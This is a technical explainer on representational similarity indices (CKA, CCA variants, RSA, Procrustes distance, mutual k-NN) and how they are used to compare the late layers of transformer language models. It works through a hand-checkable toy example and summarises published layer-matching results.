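# Representational similarity indices for comparing late transformer layers

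## What is compared when two layers are compared

A representational similarity index is a rule for computing a single number that measures how similar the internal activity is in two neural networks, or in two layers of one network. Psychologists and neuroscientists made such comparisons between people, and between monkey and human brains, long before large language models existed. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to present the same stimuli to both systems and measure how similar their internal responses are. With language models, the stimuli are texts, and the responses can be recorded exactly because anyone who has a model's weights can read every number it computes.

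Researchers use the indices to ask whether models trained separately by different companies process text in the same way. They disagree most about the late layers, roughly the last third of a model. Some find that models become less similar there, some find that models match at every depth, and some doubt that the scores can show which is true.

### From a text to a table of numbers

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector separately. Each step computes an update and adds it to the token's existing vector, and this running total is called the residual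 stream. After the last layer, the model applies a final normalization, which scales the vector to a standard size and multiplies its coordinates by learned factors. It then multiplies the result by the output vocabulary matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token, to get a score for each possible next token.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026). In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) gave this model 2,048 texts from a collection of web pages and recorded the vector of each text's last token at the end of every layer. Each layer therefore yields an activation matrix with 2,048 rows, one per input text, and 4,096 columns, one per dimension of the vector.

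An index takes two such matrices, whose rows must correspond to the same texts in the same order. The number of columns can differ. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compares five small models, of which Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 dimensions and the rest have 2,048. Some indices accept unequal widths. For the others, researchers either pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or, as Gabriel and colleagues did, reduce both matrices to the same number of main directions.

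### Why the columns do not line up

Column 7 of one model does not inherently correspond to column 7 of another, because the coordinate axes themselves are arbitrary, not just their order. Let $x$ be a token's vector, written as a row, which a layer multiplies by a weight matrix $W$. If we rotate the vector with a matrix $Q$ for which $Q^\top Q = I$, and replace the weights by $Q^\top W$, the layer computes $(xQ)(Q^\top W) = xW$, as before. If we also multiply the layer's output weights by $Q$, its update is in the rotated coordinates and can be added to the rotated stream.

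The rotation argument still holds with the normalization used between layers in most recent models. These models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, and rotation doesn't change that size. RMSNorm's learned factors have to be moved into the neighboring weights first. Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats one direction differently from the rest. *SliceGPT* (2024), which introduced a compression method based on the rotation argument, shows how to fold that subtraction into the neighboring weights as well. The same rotation has to be applied to the token vectors, every layer and the output matrix, as *ARO* (2026) points out. Each model then has infinitely many rotated versions with identical outputs but different numbers in every column.

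The algebra proves only that a model's function does not determine its axes. Training may still make particular coordinates distinctive, and trained models tend to have a few outlier dimensions with values far larger than the others.

An index should therefore ignore such meaningless changes. It is invariant to a kind of change if its value stays the same when one or both matrices are changed in that way. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey, sets out the standard kinds of change; the examples here are illustrative.

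| Change to the matrix $X$ | In symbols | Example | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | $XP$ | Columns 7 and 3,000 swap places | Same | Same |
| Rotation or reflection | $XQ$, with $Q^\top Q = I$ | A quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) | Same | Same |
| Uniform scaling | $aX$, with $a > 0$ | Every number doubles | All grow by the factor $a$ | Same |
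| Translation | $X + \mathbf{1}b^\top$ | Every row gains 5 in column 7 | Same | Change |
| Invertible linear map | $XA$, with $A$ invertible | Column 7 grows a hundredfold, the others stay | Change | Change |

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA (centered kernel alignment) to this field, argues that an index should not ignore every invertible linear map, even though the next layer's weights can undo any of them. The paper proves that when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, an index with this invariance returns the same value for every full-rank matrix, because some invertible linear map turns any such matrix into any other. The theorem applies to Wolfram and Schein's 2,048 texts in 4,096 dimensions. More than 4,096 texts would be needed before such an index could distinguish one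 layer of Llama-3.1-8B from another.

Kornblith and colleagues also objected that networks starting from different random weights develop similar large directions of variation, so the relative size of directions carries information that an index should keep. They settled on invariance to rotation and uniform scaling, and most work on language models has followed them.

It is less clear whether a comparison should ignore translation. A constant shift can change the output of a model whose last step has no bias term to cancel it, but biases in earlier layers can add such shifts arbitrarily. Most researchers avoid the issue by subtracting each column's mean before comparing. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared 7-billion-parameter models with and without this step and got similar results.

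### Which vector stands for a text

A text of a hundred tokens has a hundred vectors at every layer, and researchers have to choose which of them to include in the matrix. Using all of them works when both models share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It usually fails when the models come from different developers. One tokenizer may split a sentence into 20 tokens and another into 23, so the two matrices have different numbers of rows and no row can be matched with certainty to a row in the other matrix.

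Many studies keep only the last token's vector from each text. In models that process text from left to right, only this vector can draw on the entire text. The model also uses it to predict what comes next, so it has much the same role in every text. However, it may reflect how a text ends more than what the text is about. Wolfram and Schein looked up the texts nearest to a web page about ice climbing at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. These texts had little subject matter in common, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

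Averaging over all tokens also gives one row per text, however the tokenizer splits it. Gabriel and colleagues compared the average with four single-token choices (first, middle, last and largest) at the middle layer of their five models. In three of the four transformers, the largest vector was the first token's, where attention tends to concentrate regardless of the text. In each transformer, at least one single-token choice collapsed the texts onto a single axis. Averaging had neither problem, although in Mamba, the only non-transformer, the last token separated the types of text better. The comparison used 200 short inputs written by the researchers, so its results are more a useful warning than a general rule.

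Researchers must also choose whether to compare representations before or after the final normalization, a choice that papers seldom discuss. This step divides each row by its size and then multiplies each column by its own factor. Neither operation is a rotation or a uniform scaling, so an index invariant only to those two can give different scores before and after the step. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) took their main results from the penultimate layer and then repeated the analysis across depth. They caution that the last values in the depth analysis need not match the main results, because a normalization step lies between the two.

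### Matching layers and reading a heatmap

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layer 30 is proportionally deeper in Llama than in Gemma. The common remedy is to use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma both have a relative depth of 0.5.

Matching layers by relative depth is a convention, and it only loosely reflects which layers correspond. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral-7B, which has 32, the early layers matched almost one to one by layer number, while the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the smaller one. Layer 15 is at relative depth 0.19 in Llama and 0.47 in Mistral. This mismatch affects any curve of similarity against relative depth. Studies also start counting at different points. Gabriel and colleagues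 put zero at the token vectors before any layer has acted, where representations are very similar across models just because the same words recur in the same texts.

A heatmap shows the index for every pair of layers, so the pairs don't have to be chosen in advance. Its rows are the layers of one model and its columns the layers of the other, which gives 32 by 42 cells for the Llama and Gemma models. Wolfram and Schein used mutual k-NN, the average share of a text's $k$ nearest neighbors that two layers have in common. With $k$ at 10, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of the ice-climbing page's ten neighbors in common. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 had six in common, though none of the ten neighbors at Llama's layer 30 were among those at its layer 10. The overlap expected by chance would be about half a percent.

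When layers resemble their counterparts more than any other layers, a bright diagonal runs from corner to corner. A bright square means that a whole run of layers is similar. The brightness of the diagonal is separate from how much it stands out from the cells around it. In the comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B, the diagonal fades toward the late layers. Wolfram and Schein attribute this not to divergence but to the late layers all being fairly similar to one another, so that no single pairing stands out.

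### Four kinds of comparison

Claims about late layers come from four kinds of experiment, and a result from one does not carry over to the others.

A researcher can compare layers within a single model, where the inputs, tokenizer and width are identical. Neighboring layers already share most of their content because every layer adds to the same residual stream. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) gives CKA heatmaps of such comparisons, with blocks of similar layers along the diagonal. These heatmaps show how a model changes with depth, but not whether another model changes in the same way.

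Training two copies of one architecture on the same data from different random seeds shows how much variation chance alone produces. Kornblith and colleagues used such copies to test whether each index rates a layer in one copy as most similar to the corresponding layer in the other. Across ten small image-recognition networks, CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent for the best version of SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). On transformers the results were much closer, and every index they tried passed.

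A base model and its fine-tuned version (the same model after further training on a narrower task) start from the same weights. They usually also share a tokenizer, so a researcher can compare them token by token. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports CKA at every layer between four pre-trained models and versions of them fine-tuned on several tasks, with the largest changes in the later layers. This is evidence about where further training changes a model, but two models that never shared weights could differ in other layers.

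The hardest comparison is between model families, such as Llama and Gemma, where the developer, training data, tokenizer, width and depth may all differ. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 models in this way, for a total of 91 pairs. Comparing two sizes of one family is of intermediate difficulty, since width and depth change but most of the recipe does not.

### The question in dispute

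The main dispute is whether the late layers of separately trained models, especially models from different families, differ more than their early layers. They might, because late layers prepare scores for a particular vocabulary, and vocabularies differ between developers. But the models all learn to predict much the same kind of text, and the late layers are closest to that shared task, which suggests they could be similar. Wolfram and Schein give a similar reason why one might expect the earliest and latest layers to be the most alike across models.

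In their 24 models, the best match for a layer was about equally good at every depth, so they found neither pattern. They contrast this with a 2020 study in which John Wu and colleagues examined an earlier generation of language models, including BERT, and found that early layers were more alike across models than late ones.

The two studies used different models and different indices, so either difference could explain the conflict. Wu and Khosla's work makes the index a serious candidate, because they ran 16 models, from BERT to Mistral-7B, on the same sentences and changed only the index. On a broad sample of sentences, agreement between models declined overall with depth under RSA (representational similarity analysis), which correlates the distances between inputs in one model with those in another. Agreement rose through the middle layers under Procrustes, which rotates one model's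 matrix onto the other's.

Using the same index does not make the results agree either. Gabriel and colleagues also correlated distances between averaged token vectors. In their five models, the correlation fell from at least 0.90 at the token vectors to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle of the network, then rose to about 0.65 at the final layer.

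## How CKA, SVCCA, Procrustes distance and RSA are computed

Four inputs and two tiny layers are enough to show how the indices differ, and the numbers are small enough to check by hand. The layers draw on three patterns, each of which lists one dimension's values for inputs 1 to 4:

$$x_1=(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad x_2=(1,-1,1,-1),\qquad x_3=(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Every pattern has a mean of zero, and any two have a dot product of zero, so they are uncorrelated. Layer $X$ has the columns $x_1$ and $x_2$, and layer $Y$ has the columns $x_1$ and $x_3$, so the layers share one dimension and each has one unrelated to the other layer.

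In each layer, the four inputs lie at the corners of a square. In $X$, input 1 is at (1, 1), input 2 at (1, −1), input 3 at (−1, 1) and input 4 at (−1, −1). In $Y$, inputs 3 and 4 have swapped places, so input 1 is diagonally opposite input 3 instead of input 4.

In the formulas below, $X$ is an $n \times p_X$ matrix, $Y$ is an $n \times p_Y$ matrix, and every column has a mean of zero. Several indices use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values. The nuclear norm $\|M\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $M$. The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the sum of the squared entries of $M$ under the same root.

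### RSA

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed RSA for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). The units of a computational model don't correspond one to one with the channels of a brain recording, such as the voxels of a scanner image. RSA avoids having to pair them up by computing the matrix of distances between each system's responses to the stimuli, then comparing the matrices (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, 2014).

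With two layers, a researcher computes the distance between every pair of inputs in $X$, does the same in $Y$, writes both sets of distances as lists in the same order, and correlates the lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{d_X(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_Y(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is six in the example and 2,096,128 for the 2,048 texts that Wolfram and Schein used. In the example, the squared Euclidean distance is 4 along a side of the square and 8 along a diagonal.

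| Pair of inputs | Squared distance in $X$ | Squared distance in $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 and 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both lists have a mean of 16/3. The products of the deviations from that mean sum to −96/9, and the squared deviations sum to 192/9 in each list, so the correlation is −0.5. It is negative because each layer has two far pairs and no pair is far in both.

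RSA is a family of indices. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes it as a choice of two functions, an inner one that compares inputs within a layer and an outer one that compares the resulting lists. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the original proposal used Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks of the entries. Spearman and Pearson correlation give the same result in the example because the distances take just two values, but they differ in real layers because Pearson correlation on squared distances gives extra weight to the pairs that lie farthest apart.

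The inner function also determines RSA's invariances. With Euclidean distance, the score stays the same under rotation, translation and uniform scaling. Cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) changes under translation. Correlation distance, which subtracts each vector's average coordinate before taking the cosine, can also change under rotation, because rotating a vector changes its average coordinate. So the "RSA" scores reported in two papers can come from indices with different invariances.

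### CCA and SVCCA

SVCCA builds on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s. CCA finds a direction in $X$ and a direction in $Y$ along which the inputs' values correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the best pair of directions uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The $i$-th canonical correlation is

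$$\rho_i=\max_{a_i,\,b_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa_i,\ Yb_i),\qquad Xa_i\perp Xa_j,\quad Yb_i\perp Yb_j\quad\text{for } j<i$$

Nobody has to search for these directions one at a time. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show how a single decomposition yields all of them:

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}=U\Lambda V^\top$$

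Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariance matrices of the two layers, $\Sigma_{XY}$ holds the covariances between them, and the singular values on the diagonal of $\Lambda$ are the canonical correlations. The outer factors on the left-hand side whiten each layer, making all its directions uncorrelated and equal in variance. In the example, both layers contain $x_1$, so $\rho_1=1$. The remaining patterns are uncorrelated, so $\rho_2=0$, and the mean canonical correlation is 0.5.

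Whitening also causes a problem for CCA, because it makes a direction in which the inputs differ only slightly, perhaps just from noise, as large as the layer's main direction. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when a matrix has a large condition number (the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest).

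The remedy proposed by Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, is to discard the small directions first. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Apply the SVD to each layer and keep the top directions that together explain 99 percent of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the directions that remain.
3. Average the canonical correlations, $\bar\rho=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i$, where $m$ is the number of directions kept in the smaller layer.

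The SVCCA paper illustrates the need for the SVD step with three layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. B and C have 200 each, of which 50 match A perfectly. B's other 150 dimensions are noise, while C's other 150 are useful. CCA gives the same coefficients for A against B as for A against C, although A captures all the useful dimensions of B and only some of those in C. If the noise in B is small, the SVD step removes it and so distinguishes B from C.

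*SVCCA* gives two versions of its 99 percent rule. The main text applies it to variance, which is proportional to the squared singular values, but the formula in the appendix applies it to the singular values themselves. If a layer has one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values of 1, the variance rule keeps one direction and the appendix rule keeps 99. Anyone comparing SVCCA scores from two papers needs to know which rule each one used, particularly for transformers, whose layers often have a few very large singular values.

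In the example both layers have equal variance in their two directions, so SVCCA discards nothing and again gives 0.5.

### Weighting the canonical correlations

Morcos and colleagues kept all the directions but objected to weighting them equally. They tracked image networks and recurrent language models through training and found that many canonical correlations with the final network were still changing long after performance had settled. They then compared the 100 directions that had stabilized best by mid-training with the 100 that had stabilized worst. The first group stayed stable while the second kept drifting, which suggested that much of what goes into a plain average is noise.

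Their variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,\,x_j\rangle|$$

In this formula, $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$, and $h_i$ is the unit-length vector of the inputs' values along $X$'s $i$-th canonical direction. A direction that accounts for more of the layer's activity gets a larger weight. When Morcos and colleagues built artificial layers from a known mixture of shared signal and unshared noise, the plain average fell steeply as they added noise dimensions, SVCCA did somewhat better, and the weighted average barely changed.

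PWCCA's weights come from only one layer, so swapping $X$ and $Y$ can change the score. Rotating $X$ can also change it, because the weights depend on absolute dot products with individual columns. Kornblith and colleagues point out that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns PWCCA into ordinary linear regression, with the score equal to the share of $X$'s variance that a linear fit from $Y$ explains. Rotating $X$ does not change this score.

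Whether the correlations are weighted before averaging can change a finding about late layers. Morcos and colleagues trained some image networks on correct labels and others on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. With projection weighting, the networks trained on correct labels became more similar to one another in their last two layers. The unweighted average also showed the broad difference between the groups, but not this rise in similarity.

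### Linear CKA and kernel CKA

CKA begins, as RSA does, with relations between inputs. Instead of distances it uses the matrix $XX^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of inputs $i$ and $j$. It then measures how well this matrix lines up with $YY^\top$. Kornblith and colleagues start from an identity that makes the comparison cheap:

$$\langle \mathrm{vec}(XX^\top),\ \mathrm{vec}(YY^\top)\rangle=\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$$

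The left side multiplies the two $n\times n$ matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The right side takes the dot product of every column of $X$ with every column of $Y$, squares each and adds them up. Both routes give the same number, so a researcher can use whichever matrices are smaller. Dividing by each layer's score with itself removes the effect of overall scale and gives linear CKA:

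$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

In the example, the only nonzero entry of $Y^\top X$ is the inner product of $x_1$ with itself, which is 4, so the numerator is 16. $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both have two 4s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{32}$ and the denominator is 32. Linear CKA is therefore 0.5.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centered matrices. This cosine can't be negative, because its numerator is a sum of squares, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Statisticians knew the linear version as the RV coefficient long before it was applied to neural networks.

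The "kernel" in the name refers to a more general version. Any valid similarity function $k$ can take the place of the dot product, with $K_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)$ for the rows of $X$ and $L_{ij}$ defined likewise for $Y$. The alignment of the two is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), originally a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

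The matrix $H=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ subtracts the row and column means. The usual nonlinear choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which falls from 1 toward 0 as the activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ move apart. A small bandwidth $\sigma$ makes the index depend mostly on close neighbors. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between activations, because with a fixed $\sigma$, doubling all of a layer's activations would change the score. They found that linear and RBF kernels mostly gave similar results and used the linear kernel by default.

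### How CKA relates to CCA

The formulas look unrelated until both are written in terms of each layer's principal directions. Let $u_X^i$ be the inputs' values along the $i$-th principal direction of $X$, scaled to unit length, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be the squared singular value, which is proportional to the variance in that direction. With $p_X\le p_Y$, Kornblith and colleagues derive

$$\frac{1}{p_X}\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac{1}{p_X}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

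CCA and linear CKA both sum the overlaps between every principal direction of one layer and every principal direction of the other. CCA weights all overlaps equally, while CKA weights each one by the variances of the two directions. For layers of equal width, whitening both and then computing linear CKA gives the mean squared canonical correlation.

The two indices agree in the example only because every direction there has the same variance. If $x_1$ were much larger than the other pattern in both layers, CKA would rise toward 1, while the canonical correlations would stay at 1 and 0. Both results are valid, but CKA gives a large shared direction more weight than a small unshared one, whereas the canonical correlations don't depend on the size of either.

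### Why RSA is negative when CKA is positive

CKA and RSA are so closely related that their disagreement over the example, 0.5 against −0.5, needs explaining. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* presents both as ways of comparing $XX^\top$ with $YY^\top$. Squared distances contain the same information as dot products between centered inputs. If $D$ is the matrix of squared distances in $X$, subtracting its row and column means and multiplying by −½ recovers $XX^\top$ exactly:

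$$-\tfrac12\,HDH=XX^\top$$

The indices differ in which entries they use and what they subtract from them. CKA uses all 16 entries of the matrix, including the four on the diagonal, which compare each input with itself. Each diagonal entry is 2 in both layers, so together they contribute $4\times 2\times 2=16$ to the numerator. An off-diagonal entry is 0 for inputs at adjacent corners of the square and −2 for inputs at opposite corners. Since no two inputs are opposite each other in both layers, the off-diagonal entries contribute nothing, and the CKA score comes entirely from the diagonal.

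RSA leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance from the other entries. The correlation then depends on whether pairs that are farther apart than average in $X$ are also farther apart than average in $Y$. In the example, no pair is far apart in both layers, so the correlation is −0.5, the lowest possible with two far pairs out of six in each layer. Debiased CKA, which corrects for small samples and also leaves out the diagonal, gives −0.5 here as well.

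Both scores are accurate because the layers share half of their directions but differ completely in which inputs are far apart. A positive CKA therefore does not guarantee even weak agreement between two layers' distances.

Some versions of RSA can be equivalent to CKA. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* treats centered RSA as equivalent to CKA, and *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) cites a result that linear CKA equals RSA on whitened distances under certain conditions. Most language-model comparisons that use RSA apply neither centering nor whitening.

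### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance works on the inputs' positions directly. It rotates or reflects one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|Y-XQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|Y^\top X\|_*$$

The best $Q$ can be computed exactly. When the square is expanded, only the term $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XQ)$ depends on $Q$. If the SVD of $X^\top Y$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, then $Q=UV^\top$ maximizes this trace, and the maximum is the sum of the singular values. Procrustes is one of the indices that require layers of equal width.

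Procrustes distance is invariant to rotation by its formula alone. Researchers make it invariant to translation by subtracting the column means, and to uniform scaling by dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm. After both steps, the squared distance ranges from 0, when one layer is a rotated copy of the other, to 2, when the two are uncorrelated.

In the example, each matrix has a squared Frobenius norm of 8, and $\|Y^\top X\|_*$ is 4. After scaling, the squared distance is $1+1-2\times\frac48=1$. Geometrically, laying one square on the other makes inputs 1 and 2 coincide but leaves inputs 3 and 4 at the wrong corners, each a squared distance of 4 from its counterpart. The total is 8, or 1 after scaling, and no rotation or reflection gives a smaller total.

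Kornblith and colleagues note that Procrustes is closely related to CKA. Procrustes adds up the singular values of $Y^\top X$, while CKA adds up their squares, so a few large shared directions raise CKA more. Procrustes distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so if layer A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be very far from C. This holds because one rotation followed by another is itself a rotation. One minus CKA can violate the inequality. For example, a layer with only the column $x_1$ has a CKA of 0.71 with $X$, and so does a layer with only $x_2$, but the CKA between those two layers is 0.

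### Mutual k-NN

Mutual k-NN, the overlap measure that Wolfram and Schein used, ignores all distances except the shortest. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbors of input $i$ in the two layers, the score is

$$m_k(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Lu and colleagues credit mutual k-NN matching to Huh and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to compare models of different kinds of data, such as images and text. Despite the similar name, it differs from the older idea of mutual nearest neighbors, which finds pairs of points that are each among the other's nearest neighbors. *ReSi* includes the related k-NN Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct neighbors in the two lists combined. If two lists of ten neighbors share seven, mutual k-NN gives 0.7 and the Jaccard version gives 7/13, or about 0.54.

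With $k=2$, every input in the example has one of its two neighbors in common, so the score is 0.5. This is the lowest possible score, which agrees with RSA. Two random choices of two neighbors from the three other inputs would overlap by two thirds on average. In general, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, so a raw k-NN score means little without $k$ and $n$.

### Invariances, ranges and cost

The table gives each index in its usual form. Columns are centered, RSA and mutual k-NN use Euclidean distances, and layers are scaled to unit norm for Procrustes.

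| Index | Range | Changes that leave the score the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | −1 to 1 | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | −0.5 |
| Mean CCA | 0 to 1 | Any invertible linear map, translation | 0.5 |
| SVCCA | 0 to 1 | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation; other linear maps only if the same subspace survives the cut | 0.5 |
| PWCCA | 0 to 1 | Uniform scaling, translation | 0.5 |
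| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | 0.5 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0 (same) to 2 | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | 1 |
| Mutual k-NN | 0 to 1 | Rotation, uniform scaling, translation | 0.5 ($k=2$) |

Differences in computing time become noticeable when filling in a whole heatmap. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 42-layer one takes 1,344 cells. For RSA and mutual k-NN, most of the work is computing distances, which is done only once for each of the 74 layers. Linear CKA needs only matrix products. Procrustes needs a new SVD for every cell, and the time for that grows roughly with the cube of the layer's width. For CCA, Raghu and colleagues roughly estimate that computing time grows with the 2.5th power of the number of dimensions, so doubling the width makes the computation take between five and six times as long. *MIPIC* (2026), which presents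 a training method for text embeddings, gives this computing time as one reason to prefer CKA.

The number of inputs matters more for RSA and kernel CKA, since both need a table of all pairs of inputs. For 75,804 tokens, this table has about 5.7 billion entries and takes 23 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Linear CKA avoids the table by working with the columns.

### The case against ignoring every linear map

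CCA's invariance to all invertible linear maps was originally considered an advantage. Morcos and colleagues argued that a network usually applies such a map to a layer's output before using it, so two layers that differ only by a linear map differ only superficially. Kornblith and colleagues replied by proving that such an index is useless for very wide layers.

The proof is short. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two matrices with $n$ rows and $p\ge n$ columns, both of rank $n$. Add rows to each until it is a square invertible matrix, $X'$ or $Y'$. Then $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and $XA=Y$. An index $s$ that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore satisfy

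$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$$

for any third layer $Z$. Since $X$ and $Y$ were arbitrary, the score carries no information about either.

With four inputs, each centered column can vary in only three independent ways, so a layer with three linearly independent centered columns spans every possible pattern. If one such layer contains measured activations and another contains random numbers, every canonical correlation between them is 1. A rotation-invariant index would still capture how the distances between inputs differ in the two layers.

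More data would get around the theorem, but Kornblith and colleagues also objected that full linear invariance doesn't fit how networks learn. Gradient descent is sensitive to scale. In the linear case, it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Rotating the inputs makes no difference to it, so rotation invariance is consistent with how networks learn.

There is no obvious compromise between the two positions, because an index that is invariant to both rotation and a separate rescaling of each column is invariant to everything CCA is. The SVD breaks every invertible linear map into a rotation, a rescaling of each column and another rotation.

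Normalization between a transformer's layers further weakens the original argument for CCA. An arbitrary linear map changes the sizes of different vectors by different factors, and after normalization no fixed set of weights in the next step can undo the effect.

### Matching layers across random seeds

Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test checks whether an index pairs each layer of a network with its counterpart in a copy trained from a different random seed. They first ran it on ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They left out the output layer of each ten-layer network, so guessing would succeed about 11 percent of the time.

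They repeated the test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, alternating between attention and feed-forward, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. The right-hand column below shows the results after each sublayer has added its update to the residual stream. Guessing would succeed about 8 percent of the time.

| Index | Image networks, % correct | Translation transformers, % correct |
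|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ at 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ at 0.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ at 0.8 | 99.3 | 90.0 |

On the image networks, CKA was nearly always right except at the smallest bandwidth, while the CCA family did about as well as guessing. Mean CCA did worse than that, so it must have favored particular wrong layers. Varying the SVCCA threshold from 50 to 99 percent didn't help. Normalization mattered a great deal, since linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without its denominator, was right only 22.2 percent of the time.

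This casts doubt on some early evidence about late layers. Raghu and colleagues compared two image architectures with a CCA-based method and found that their layers became less similar toward the output. Kornblith and colleagues ran their own comparison of two architectures and got a similar result with SVCCA, but only CKA showed a meaningful correspondence between the layers.

CKA's 99.3 percent accuracy does not carry over to language models. On the transformers' residual stream, linear CKA was the second-worst index in the table, behind every version of CCA. Its accuracy also depended on where in the sublayer Kornblith and colleagues took the activations. It reached 95.6 percent after the step that multiplies each normalized coordinate by a learned factor, 22 percentage points higher than on the residual stream. At that step, linear CKA also showed attention and feed-forward sublayers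 forming two distinct groups, which CCA cannot detect because it ignores the rescaling of individual dimensions.

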